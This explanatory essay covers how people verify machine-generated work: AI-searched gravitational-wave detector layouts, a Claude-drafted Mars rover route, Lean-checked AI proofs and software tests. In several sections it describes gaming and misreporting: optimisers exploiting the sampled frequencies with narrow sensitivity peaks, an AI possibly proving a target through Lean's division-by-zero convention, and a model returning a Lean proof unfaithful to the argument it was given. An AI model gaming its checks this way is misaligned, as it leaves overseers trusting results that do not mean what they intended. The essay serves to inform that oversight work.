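Nobody can build a gravitational-wave detector just to test a design. LIGO, the American observatory, splits a laser beam between two arms four kilometres long and compares the light that returns. A passing wave changes the arms' relative length by less than the width of a proton. Building the observatory and making it sensitive enough to detect that change took more than 20 years.

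*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a computer search for better detector layouts. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts. To avoid trying them one by one, the researchers defined a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, each with adjustable settings. A mirror that lets all the light through is effectively absent, so gradually changing the settings can turn one layout into another. The largest grid had 463 settings.

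For each design, a simulator calculated the noise in the detector's output divided by its response to a gravitational wave. The objective was

score to minimise = sum over 100 frequencies of log(noise ÷ response) + penalties for excessive laser power

A program called Urania ran 1,000 searches in parallel, each following the slope of the score downhill. It drew starting points from a shared pool that favoured good designs and removed elements that had no effect. The project took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

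The researchers used Voyager, a design for a future LIGO detector, as the comparison and re-tuned its settings for each task. This was fair, because any advantage over the re-tuned version has to come from the layout.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest gain in sensitivity | Designs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times | 7 |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times | 10 |
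| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times | 3 |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times | 39 |

The designs add up to 59, which matches one of the paper's captions, but the text gives a total of 50. Each gain is the maximum within its range. The average gain for supernovae is only a factor of 1.6.

All of these results come from simulation. The paper's main comparisons exclude seismic noise and thermal noise (the random jitter of warm mirror coatings), though an appendix covers thermal noise.

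### Which strange features made sense

Rana Adhikari, a Caltech physicist who helped improve LIGO, told Quanta Magazine (*AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*) that the first designs were incomprehensible and had no sense of symmetry. Even after the team cleaned them up, he would have called one ridiculous if a student had proposed it, and the team needed months to understand it.

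The researchers cleaned up the design by testing which parts could be removed. They set each mirror or beam splitter to let through as much light as possible, or as little, and kept the change if sensitivity hardly fell. They removed unnecessary spaces in the same way. This stage removed most of the lasers.

The general-use design still included an extra three-kilometre cavity, which light passes through on its way out. The team linked it to a decades-old theoretical idea for reducing quantum noise that nobody had tried in an experiment. Quanta Magazine attributes the idea to Russian physicists. A small part of the light also leaks from this cavity back into the detector, and somebody tidying the design might well block the leak. Krenn and colleagues compared the design with and without the leak, and found that the leak improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

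The puzzling part of the supernova design was a pair of mirrors weighing only 10 grams each. This time the researchers removed a physical effect instead of a part, by setting the mass of every mirror in the simulation to infinity so that light could no longer push them. With the effect restored, the signal was about a thousand times stronger and the noise only slightly greater, which explains why the design includes mirrors with so little mass that light can move them.

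The third design the researchers studied closely, for detecting neutron star mergers, was the least intuitive. To get a simpler version that people could follow, they accepted half the sensitivity of the original. The expected number of detections grows roughly with the cube of sensitivity, so the simpler version would detect only about one-eighth as many mergers, which means that some of what they removed was useful.

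Understanding a design on paper is weaker evidence than building it. In a related case, Mario Krenn's group also used software to design a quantum optics experiment that entangles (links the states of) two particles with no shared past. Quanta Magazine reports that Krenn was convinced the unfamiliar layout was wrong until a separate mathematical analysis confirmed it. In December 2024 a team in China reported that it had built the experiment and that it worked.

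### Designs that exploit the test

When Krenn and colleagues scored designs at fewer than 100 frequencies, Urania produced some with very narrow sensitivity peaks exactly at the tested frequencies. A real wave would almost always fall between the peaks, where such a detector is much less sensitive. Removing parts wouldn't expose this flaw, because removing any element that shaped a peak would lower the score and make that element look necessary.

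Scoring designs at more frequencies makes the trick harder but still possible. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which uses a team of AI agents to design the same kind of detector, also scores designs at 100 frequencies between 20 and 5,000 Hz. Each frequency is about 5.7% higher than the one before, which leaves gaps of nearly 60 Hz around 1,000 Hz. An overseer can check a finished design with little computation by scoring it again halfway between the original frequencies. The new score formula includes quantum noise and two kinds of laser noise but still omits thermal noise, so designs from this search need a separate check for it.

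Engineers would also have to hold some beam splitters in the designs to within about 0.1% of the intended reflectivity, while other settings could be off by 10%, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's project page, *Generative Optical Design*. *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025) reports that adjusting a single setting can change a detector's quality by several orders of magnitude.

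*Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) combines reinforcement learning with the slope-following method and limits the search from the beginning to designs within boundaries that people set. These limits should make the results easier to build, but they may also exclude layouts that no person would have considered. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn expect more unconventional designs and argue that physicists will need new tools to understand them.

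### What removing parts can miss

Suppose two parts of a machine can each do the same job. Removing either one changes nothing because the other takes over, so both look unnecessary when tested one at a time. But the machine fails if an engineer removes both.

Testing every combination would give a definite answer, but 30 parts have 2³⁰ subsets, about a billion. At Thompson's five seconds per test, that would take 170 years. Testing all 435 pairs takes 36 minutes and would reveal that A and B back each other up, but it would miss a group of three parts that do the same.

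Thompson's procedure handles backups better, because it leaves each harmless change in place before trying the next. It removes whichever of A and B it tests first, and then has to keep the other. A single run gives a smaller machine that works, but it doesn't show which of the removed parts were ornamental. Repeating the procedure in random orders helps. A and B each survive half the time, so the chance that ten runs all remove A is about 1 in 1,000, and the ten runs need only about 300 tests. A part that survives in some runs but not others has a backup, and one that never survives is probably ornamental. The repeated runs could still miss more complicated dependencies, such as a part that matters only after ten particular others have gone.

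If noise hides changes below 1%, ten parts that each contribute 0.5% will all look useless, although together they contribute 5%. This happened in the top left corner of Thompson's circuit. Investigators can catch the error by comparing the final, stripped-down version with the original, using a longer test than the one that guided the removals.

The hardest parts to judge are those that matter only in conditions the test leaves out. A short test can miss the value of a part that prevents a rare failure. In other cases, more runs wouldn't help because the test omits the relevant physics. While simplifying their detectors, Krenn and colleagues shortened some of the long cavities and adjusted the mirrors to compensate, since the length made no difference to their objective. They later found that designs with short cavities had unacceptably high thermal noise, because a longer cavity allows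 a wider beam, which averages out more of the jitter in the mirror coating. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

### Putting a price on parts

Designers can also discourage useless parts during the search by adding a simplicity penalty to the objective:

score to minimise = expected cost + λ × (number of parts)

The penalty leads the optimiser to leave out idle parts, which previously had no effect on its score. The optimiser also leaves out any part whose benefit is smaller than λ, so the penalty can remove safety margins.

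Whether the optimiser keeps a useful backup depends on what the expected loss includes. Suppose a controller fails on 1% of missions and each failure counts as a loss of 1,000, giving an expected loss of 10. Adding an equally reliable, independent backup reduces the chance that both fail to 0.01% and the expected loss to 0.1. The backup is worth 9.9, so the optimiser keeps it if the penalty for adding a controller is λ = 5. A second backup would be worth only about 0.1, so the optimiser leaves it out. Both choices seem reasonable. But if the simulated missions never include a controller failure, the first backup is worth nothing and any penalty removes it, whereas without a penalty it might have survived by chance.

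A simplicity penalty is therefore safest when the tests already include failures, heat, worn parts and manufacturing errors, as in Thompson's plan for ten different chips. Designers who aren't sure their tests cover enough can leave the penalty out of the search, simplify the design afterwards, and check the result under conditions that neither step used. The extra elements may also help the search. Urania's grids contain far more mirrors than any final design needs, and that surplus lets one layout change gradually into another.

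The number of parts is also a poor measure of how easy a design is to understand. Thompson's circuit uses only 32 cells, probably far fewer than a conventional design would need, partly because it relies on physical effects that no wiring diagram shows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes an evolved set of rules that seemed too short for its task because it relied partly on implicit conditions outside the rules. A penalty on parts encourages such designs, since relying on stray coupling between cells or on the temperature of the room doesn't increase the penalty.

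Human designers keep circuits understandable by restricting how the parts interact, for example by making every cell wait for a clock. An optimiser can work under the same restrictions. Its circuits will probably be larger, but an engineer who removes a part will have a much better chance of working out what it did.

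## A Mars rover route planned by a language model

NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres across Mars on 8 December 2025 and another 246 metres two days later. Both times it followed a route drafted by Anthropic's Claude, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, and in this case also able to read images). The optimisers in the earlier cases searched for the plan with the best score, and engineers could say what the score was. Claude looked at pictures, proposed points on a map and revised them, without any published objective. People had no score to inspect, so they had to check the route itself.

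### Why nobody steers a rover live

Mars was 362 million km away at the time of the drives (Anthropic, *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*), so a radio signal took about 20 minutes each way. The delay varies from roughly 4 to 24 minutes as the planets move (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). The second drive took two and a half hours, at an average of just under 100 metres an hour. If a driver on Earth had seen a rock in a new picture and sent a stop command at once, the rover would have stopped about 65 metres past where it took the picture.

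The team therefore plans each drive in advance as a chain of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover starts a new set of instructions. Human drivers usually place waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, according to *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built the rover and operates it for NASA. A bad route can end a mission. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

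Human planners draft long routes by eye from high-resolution orbital pictures, then judge the nearby ground from images the rover has taken, according to *The Importance of Adaptive Decision-Making for Autonomous Long-Range Planetary Surface Mobility* (2024). They also use their judgement to set limits on wheel slip, motor current and driving time.

For long drives, the rover's planners draw keep-in zones around safe ground and keep-out zones around possible hazards. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rover estimates the possible error in its position and shrinks the safe areas on its map to allow for it. The error grows as the rover drives, until no safe path is left on the map and the rover ends the drive early.

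Human planners choose detours too. Early in the mission, they took a longer route instead of driving a kilometre through a rugged formation called Séítah. They expected the longer route to be faster because the rover could drive itself there. They were confident mainly because earlier drives on similar ground had succeeded.

### From orbital images to rover commands

For the December drives, JPL's engineers first gathered data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The other inputs were slope data from elevation maps and orbital images from HiRISE, a camera on a satellite around Mars. At best, HiRISE images show details about 25 cm across.

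Claude used these to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples. It joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and adjusted the waypoints. It then wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format that human drivers use.

The self-criticism is a weak check because the model reviewed its route using the same pictures it had planned from. It could catch a waypoint on a visible boulder, but not one beside a ripple too faint to see from orbit. Writing the plan in the drivers' format probably helped more, since a person can read a short list of waypoints line by line but could not read the billions of scores in the collision-avoidance table that way.

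The engineers next ran the commands through JPL's digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (the kinds of readings a rover sends back to Earth). JPL says this was to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes the simulation more broadly, as a check on the rover's projected positions and on hazards along the route.

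A simulated rover can carry out every command correctly even if the real ground is softer than the simulated ground. The 500,000 figure is the number of quantities checked, not the number of different drives or ground conditions the engineers tried. Neither organisation explains where the simulator's terrain came from. If it came from the orbital data that Claude used, it would have the same gaps as the plan.

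### What the engineers changed

Human drivers reviewed the plans and, by Anthropic's account, made only minor changes. Anthropic describes one, made where the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Pictures from the rover's ground-level cameras, which Claude hadn't seen, showed the ripples more clearly, and the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. They presumably used shorter segments, which would give the rover less room to drift towards the sand.

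JPL's announcement says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners. This applies to the orbital pictures and slope data, but not to the ground-level images that led to the correction. The announcement also says the route was created "without the input of human route planners". But according to the caption to NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI*, human drivers set the first stretch of the second drive, using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead. Claude drafted most of the route, and people drafted the rest and corrected Claude's draft.

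Loon's engineers overrode a zigzag route that later turned out to work, because they weren't looking at the winds the software was using. On Mars, the people had information the model lacked, so their correction was probably right. We can't tell whether it was necessary, because the rover drove only the corrected route.

The drivers also had time to check the plan. A parked rover is usually safe, so they could have held back a doubtful plan for a day. Perseverance's self-driven trips averaged about 130 metres a day in the 2025 paper, and losing that much progress is far less serious than driving into a sand trap.

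### What the rover decided for itself

Perseverance's own navigation software, ENav, chooses the path between waypoints. ENav is a programmed optimiser of the kind described in earlier sections. NASA reports that it checks for hazards up to 15 metres ahead and compares different paths within the zones people have drawn.

*MLNav* (2022) describes the standard set of candidate paths in its tests of ENav. The rover can't steer while driving, so each path consists of a turn on the spot and two fixed three-metre curves. With 14 possible turns and 11 choices for each curve, there are 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, each reaching about six metres ahead.

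ENav ranks the candidate paths, and a second program then checks the best ones for clearance. According to *Machine Learning for Mars Exploration* (2021), the second program estimates the highest and lowest position each wheel could take on the measured ground and tests the path against the worst case. If the software can't find a safe path, the drive ends. A separate safeguard measures the rover's tilt eight times a second and stops the drive if the tilt exceeds a limit (25 degrees in 2024).

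ENav examines the ground from close up and checks clearance the same way whoever placed the waypoints. A waypoint beyond an impassable row of boulders would probably end the drive early without damaging the rover. But *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that wheel slip and soft soil can make a path bad even when its geometry looks fine. In 2023 the rover's steering motors stalled twice against rocks that Verma and colleagues compare to icebergs, because only a small tip showed and the rest was held firmly underground.

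Such hazards limit how much several layers of checking can help. Suppose the simulator, the human reviewers and ENav each miss 10% of hazards. If their misses are independent, only 1 hazard in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 50 of those 1,000 are buried rocks or soft patches that none of the three can detect, at least 50 get past. A fourth check that uses the same pictures wouldn't catch those 50 either. The ripples beside the corridor were easier to deal with because the reviewers had images that the planner lacked.

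### Planned and actual routes

NASA's map of the second drive shows the path the wheels would have taken through Claude's waypoints in magenta and their actual path in orange. In an image description, NASA counts seven waypoints and describes the actual track as "very closely matching" the planned one, but doesn't give the distance between them. Seven waypoints over 246 metres are about 35 metres apart on average, well within the usual 100 metres. Neither organisation explains how Claude's ten-metre segments, which would number about 25 on a drive of that length, became seven waypoints.

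The close match suggests that ENav rarely had to make a large detour. But it is weak evidence that Claude had chosen a good route, because the keep-in zones prevented the rover from straying far, and on open ground it could have followed almost any reasonable route just as closely.

The rover's own records are more informative. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs the second drive and shows the options the rover was evaluating at each moment. The mission's drivers use the reconstruction to find out why the rover chose one path over another. They could measure how well the plan suited the terrain by counting how often ENav rejected the most direct path to the next waypoint.

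### Whether it was the safest route

The checks gave good reason to believe that the flight software could run the commands and that the projected path avoided the hazards people and software could detect. None of the published checks compared the route with other routes, so we don't know whether it was the safest.

Engineers could compare Claude's plan with one that human drivers make without seeing it, by running both over many simulated versions of the terrain. A suitable measure, used in the tests in *MLNav*, is the percentage of trials in which the rover reaches its goal without running out of time or breaking a safety limit.

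Researchers working on a lunar rover instead use a search program to pick the route by maximising a score, and a language model to start the search and explain the result. *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that even then the planner's output doesn't directly show whether a route meets the mission's objectives, such as a low risk of running over time. But a planner with an explicit score can at least rank two routes by the same rule, which isn't possible with Claude's waypoints alone.

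### Harder ground

Between 20 March and 24 May 2024, Perseverance crossed ground so rough that ENav, with its cautious settings, couldn't find a safe way through. Human drivers took over and planned each day's drive only as far as they could safely see. The rover averaged 43 metres a day, about a third of the usual self-driven distance.

Claude's method would probably have been little use there. Claude chose waypoints from orbital images and relied on ENav to steer the rover between them, so the rover would often have stopped before reaching the next one. Claude would have needed ground-level pictures to plan the short drives that did work, and it didn't have them in December 2025.

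Steep slopes caused a different problem. After two uphill drives stopped short in August 2024, the team ran thousands of simulations, which indicated that driving would remain safe and successful if they raised the tilt that ENav could plan for from 20 to 24 degrees. They made the change, and the rover had no more trouble finding a path. But on loose, sandy slopes soon afterwards, four out of five drives ended early because the wheels slipped too much. The safety limits worked, but good simulation results hadn't ensured that the rover would finish its drives.

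### What two drives can show

As of October 2026, NASA doesn't appear to have announced any more AI-planned drives, and two successful drives are too few to establish a failure rate. A method that fails on three drives out of four would still have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding on both. As with the delivery vehicle in the first section, showing that failures are rare would take far more runs.

The drives also tested the whole process, including the human corrections. If people catch most of Claude's mistakes, the process can be safe even if the drafts are poor. The quality of the drafts matters if JPL wants people to review them less closely. Engineers can measure it without risking the rover. They could ask Claude to plan drives that Perseverance has already made, using only the images available beforehand, and compare the drafts with what the rover later saw and where it slipped. They would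 have to keep records of those drives out of the material they give the model for the test to be fair.

The claim about time saved also needs better evidence. Anthropic, which sells the model, reports the engineers' estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time and make journeys more consistent. JPL's announcement doesn't give a figure. A fair comparison would time route planning with and without Claude, from the first image to the approved commands. It would include the hours drivers spend reviewing Claude's draft and a share of the time spent preparing its instructions.

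JPL has reported a more concrete time saving from another tool, which checks whether the rover can safely grind a patch of rock clean for study. Verma and colleagues write that it cut these checks from hours to seconds and the whole activity from three planning cycles to two. The rover used the shorter schedule for six patches and never had to fall back on the longer one. These are still JPL's own figures, but outsiders can see what the team counted.

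## Checking machine-written proofs and programs

JPL's engineers had to judge Claude's route by studying the ground it crossed, because the plan alone couldn't show that the route was right. Some answers contain everything needed to check them. If a computer factors 8,051 into 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the computer found them.

A certificate is extra output that lets a simple, independent program confirm a result. A certifying algorithm produces one with every answer. Finding an answer may be very hard even when checking it is easy. For example, nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to factorise a typical thousand-digit number, but multiplying the factors to check them takes an instant. The checking program can also be just a few lines long, so people can inspect it even when they can't follow the program that found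 the answer.

A certificate supports one particular claim. Multiplying 83 by 97 shows that both are factors of 8,051, but not that they are prime. A program meant to find every factor also has to supply evidence that none are missing.

### A certificate for a route

A planner can certify a route too. In the two-route example, the planner claims that 16 is the lowest expected cost from the depot. As a certificate, it could hand over its value function, which is 16 at the depot, 12 at the junction and 0 at the destination. The checker then tests every road separately:

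V(start of road) ≤ cost of road + V(end of road)

This gives 16 ≤ 20 + 0 for the direct road, 16 ≤ 4 + 12 for the drive to the junction, and 12 ≤ 12 + 0 for the rest of the detour. All three hold. Adding these inequalities along any route cancels the intermediate values and leaves 16 ≤ the route's total. So no route can have a total below 16, and the detour's total is exactly 16.

The checker makes one comparison for each direction of each street, so it never has to compare complete routes. A square grid with 20 junctions on each side has 760 streets, so the check takes 1,520 comparisons. The same grid has more than 35 billion routes from one corner to the opposite one, even if we count only those that never turn back.

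With such a certificate, an overseer who saw the vehicle drive off in what looked like the wrong direction could immediately confirm that the step was locally justified. But the checker takes the road costs as given, so a planner with a wrong figure for the bridge could still produce a valid certificate.

### How Lean checks a proof

A mathematical proof can serve as a certificate if it is written in a language that a computer can check, such as the programming language Lean. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean. The kernel, a fairly small program at Lean's core, then accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules of logic from definitions, axioms (the basic assumptions of mathematics) or results that the kernel has already checked.

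Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a theorem small enough to follow by hand:

if p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, then p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

One proof begins by factorising p(x) as (x + 1)(x − 1)². The factor x + 1 is not negative because x is at least −1, and (x − 1)² is not negative because it is a square, so their product is not negative. Lean can confirm the factorisation by multiplying out, as we did with 8,051. If the author swaps the signs and writes (x − 1)(x + 1)², multiplying out gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different polynomial, and Lean rejects the step.

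Lean has no rule against odd steps. A proof could add 7 to both sides and then subtract it, or establish a fact about prime numbers and never use it. Lean would still accept the proof, and rightly, because a needless step can't make a valid argument invalid. Readers would find the proof strange, but they wouldn't have to understand it to know that the theorem follows.

They would have to look for gaps. Lean lets authors write the word "sorry" in place of a proof they haven't finished, and then treats that step as proven for the time being. An author can also add new axioms, and in the worst case could add the theorem itself. Both are easy for a program to find. When OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten results in August 2026, the repository reported a "sorry" count of zero, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). An error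 in the kernel could still let a false proof through, but the kernel is small enough for experts to examine, and other people can write a second one. (The theorem prover that Jeannin and colleagues used for aircraft advisories follows the same principle.)

Until recently, few mathematicians used formal proofs because writing them was laborious. Cook (2026) calls the work "excruciatingly tedious" in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. AI systems now do much of this work, as two very large proofs from the autumn of 2026 show.

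The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a breakdown is possible. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model, working together, had found a proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 17 more hours to write it in Lean and get it accepted. Bastounis and colleagues noticed that the Lean code includes a bound on the fluid's pressure that the final theorem doesn't appear to use. The bound seems to be an ornamental feature, like the idle cells in Thompson's circuit, and it does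 no harm.

The other proof concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the proof's Lean version has about a million lines. An accompanying explanation in ordinary language runs to 1,147 pages. The five physicists who assessed the claim don't profess to understand the explanation fully. They were still able to declare themselves satisfied 15 days after OpenAI's announcement because they were checking something much shorter than the proof.

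### Whether the theorem says what people meant

Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement. People still have to validate that statement by making sure it is equivalent to what they set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) points out.

Suppose an engineer wants proof that some driving policy loses the vehicle on fewer than 0.2% of trips, and writes the condition as

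losses ÷ trips < 0.002

Lean's main mathematics library defines division by zero as zero, which saves people writing proofs from handling it as a special case. A vehicle that never leaves the depot has zero losses and zero trips, so Lean computes its loss rate as 0 ÷ 0 = 0, which is below 0.002. An AI system could therefore use the parked vehicle to prove that a suitable policy exists. The proof would be valid and Lean would accept it, because the engineer forgot to require that the vehicle make any trips. A search for any proof that Lean will accept is quite likely to find such a gap, because the useless solution is much easier to prove than the intended one.

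A subtler version of this happened with Yang–Mills. The physicists checked whether the definitions in the Lean code matched the standard ones. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Further checking by Lean would not have exposed the weakness, because every inference was already valid.

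Even the stronger version may not be what the Clay Institute asked for. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description excludes "weak existence" as a solution. A weak existence proof shows that a series of ever finer approximations must have some limit, but doesn't establish enough about what the limit is like. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is of this kind, while the committee judged that the model had solved the existence part of the problem. Woit and the committee could agree on every line of Lean and still disagree about whether the proof establishes the properties of the limit that the problem calls for, which only people who know the subject can decide.

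For Navier–Stokes, the formal target is clearer because the official description sets out four precise statements. A and B would mean that flows always stay smooth. OpenAI says that it proved C and D, under which some flows break down while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. C and D do not imply that a fluid can break down with no force acting on it.

### A correct theorem beside an unchecked paper

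OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof both as a paper for people to read and as Lean code. Bastounis and colleagues show that checking the code in Lean does not verify the paper.

They first gave GPT-6 Astra the wrong factorisation of p(x) from the earlier example and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The model returned a correct proof that used the right factors. Lean accepted it, though the argument the model had been given was still wrong. The model had followed a procedure like this:

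1. Write a Lean version, using the original argument as a guide.
2. Ask Lean whether it proves the theorem.
3. If not, change it and try again.

The procedure doesn't test whether the result still resembles the original. If the original is wrong and the theorem is true, the model can succeed only by departing from the original.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found the same kind of difference. One lemma in the paper concerns an operation that undoes a differentiation. It limits the size of the first *m* derivatives of the operation's output using *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function. The closest Lean results need *m* + 5, so they prove less than the paper claims.

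The paper's version seems to be right here anyway. The function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. A limit on *m* + 4 derivatives makes the waves shrink like 1/k^(m+4). Undoing the differentiation can remove one power of k, and taking *m* derivatives removes *m* more, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the sum over all the waves is finite for any power above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean code reached the final theorem by a less efficient route, so the theorem evidently doesn't need the stronger lemma.

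Another mismatch, which is harder to dismiss as minor, concerns a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean code proves a different inequality from the paper's by a different method, and neither bound can simply replace the other. Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't verify the paper's proof, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

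If the formal statement is right, the theorem stands. But mathematicians who want to reuse the ideas will read the paper, and a faulty lemma could mislead them even if the main result is true. The paper therefore needs ordinary peer review, as Bastounis and colleagues say.

GPT-6 Astra helped to find both mismatches, taking just over three minutes for each. The model had also produced an unfaithful translation, but this was a sensible use of it because it named the formulas and lines of code that differed, so people could compare them. A reported mismatch therefore works as a small certificate, though a report of no mismatches would have given people nothing to check.

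Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing. They classify the task as harder than the halting problem (deciding, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop), which is already impossible. The result concerns handling all texts without fail, so a group of experts can still check a single theorem's statement, but it is a reason to doubt that anyone can fully automate the translation of whole papers.

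### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 main results have a Lean proof and 216 don't. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean proof could contain problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

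The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction the other two relied on. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that none of the three had a Lean proof. Lean would reject a wrong sign, just as it rejects the wrong factorisation of p(x). OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims.

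Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Changes to 17 of the 722 manuscripts don't establish an error rate of 2.4%, because nobody could have checked all of them in a day.

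Confirming a result takes much longer than withdrawing one. The best-known claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient computation, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported at the time of the release that mathematicians had not confirmed these results, and that such results usually need months or years of review. It also reported that the independent advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. The group's role was to advise on how to publish, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes it as having confirmed the findings.

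Individual mathematicians have sampled the collection. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, an expert on Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs.

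Those are also the ones that depend most on clear writing. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. If a paper like that has a Lean proof, experts can at least read the formal statement and trust that it has been proved. Without one, they have to work through the argument themselves or wait for somebody to formalise it. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and it called the result a serious hallucination. That answer gives people nothing they can check, so it is weak evidence against the proof, just as a second Go engine's approval would be weak evidence for a move.

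Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers judge the unformalised proofs. Suppose the model solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and wrote convincing but wrong proofs for 2% of the other 3,700. That makes 74 wrong results, about a fifth of the 374 apparent successes. If it had solved 300 out of only 400 problems, the same 2% rate would have added only two wrong results. A Lean proof avoids this problem unless the formal statement is faulty.

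Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. That seems right, since experts' time is scarce. Announcing those first would have delayed the rest, but readers could have spent that time checking statements instead of looking for sign errors.

The Navier–Stokes result was not part of this batch. It has a Lean proof. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled it was solved. The Clay Institute will take longer to judge it, because its rules require publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

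### Tests cover only part of what a program should do

Programs can also come with formal proofs, but someone must first write an exact specification of what the program should do, and most software has none. Developers usually rely on tests instead. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected output, so a collection of tests is a partial specification.

Suppose a program has to recognise leap years, and its tests cover 2000, 2023, 2024 and 2025. A program that accepts every year divisible by 4 passes all four tests. But it is wrong about 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. More tests would help, but they can't cover every input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10²² years.

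Tests can also reject correct programs. If the specification requires an error message when somebody types letters, but the test checks for the exact words "not a year", a program that prints "invalid year" fails.

OpenAI found many such tests when it audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. This benchmark consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that the tests pass. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these (82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower among the other 362 problems, because unfair tests are one reason models fail. But auditing failures is a poor way to find tests that are too lenient, because a wrong program that passes them counts as a success.

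A developer who relies on tests therefore has to allow for both kinds of error. When a program fails, someone can read the failing test and decide whether the test is reasonable, but nothing prompts anyone to check a wrong program that passes.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Tests are more useful when a program already exists and developers are only translating it into another language. The team behind Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, reportedly ported 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. In such a port, the old version can serve as the specification. Developers can run both versions on the same inputs and investigate every difference, and they can reuse any old tests that check only the program's outward behaviour.

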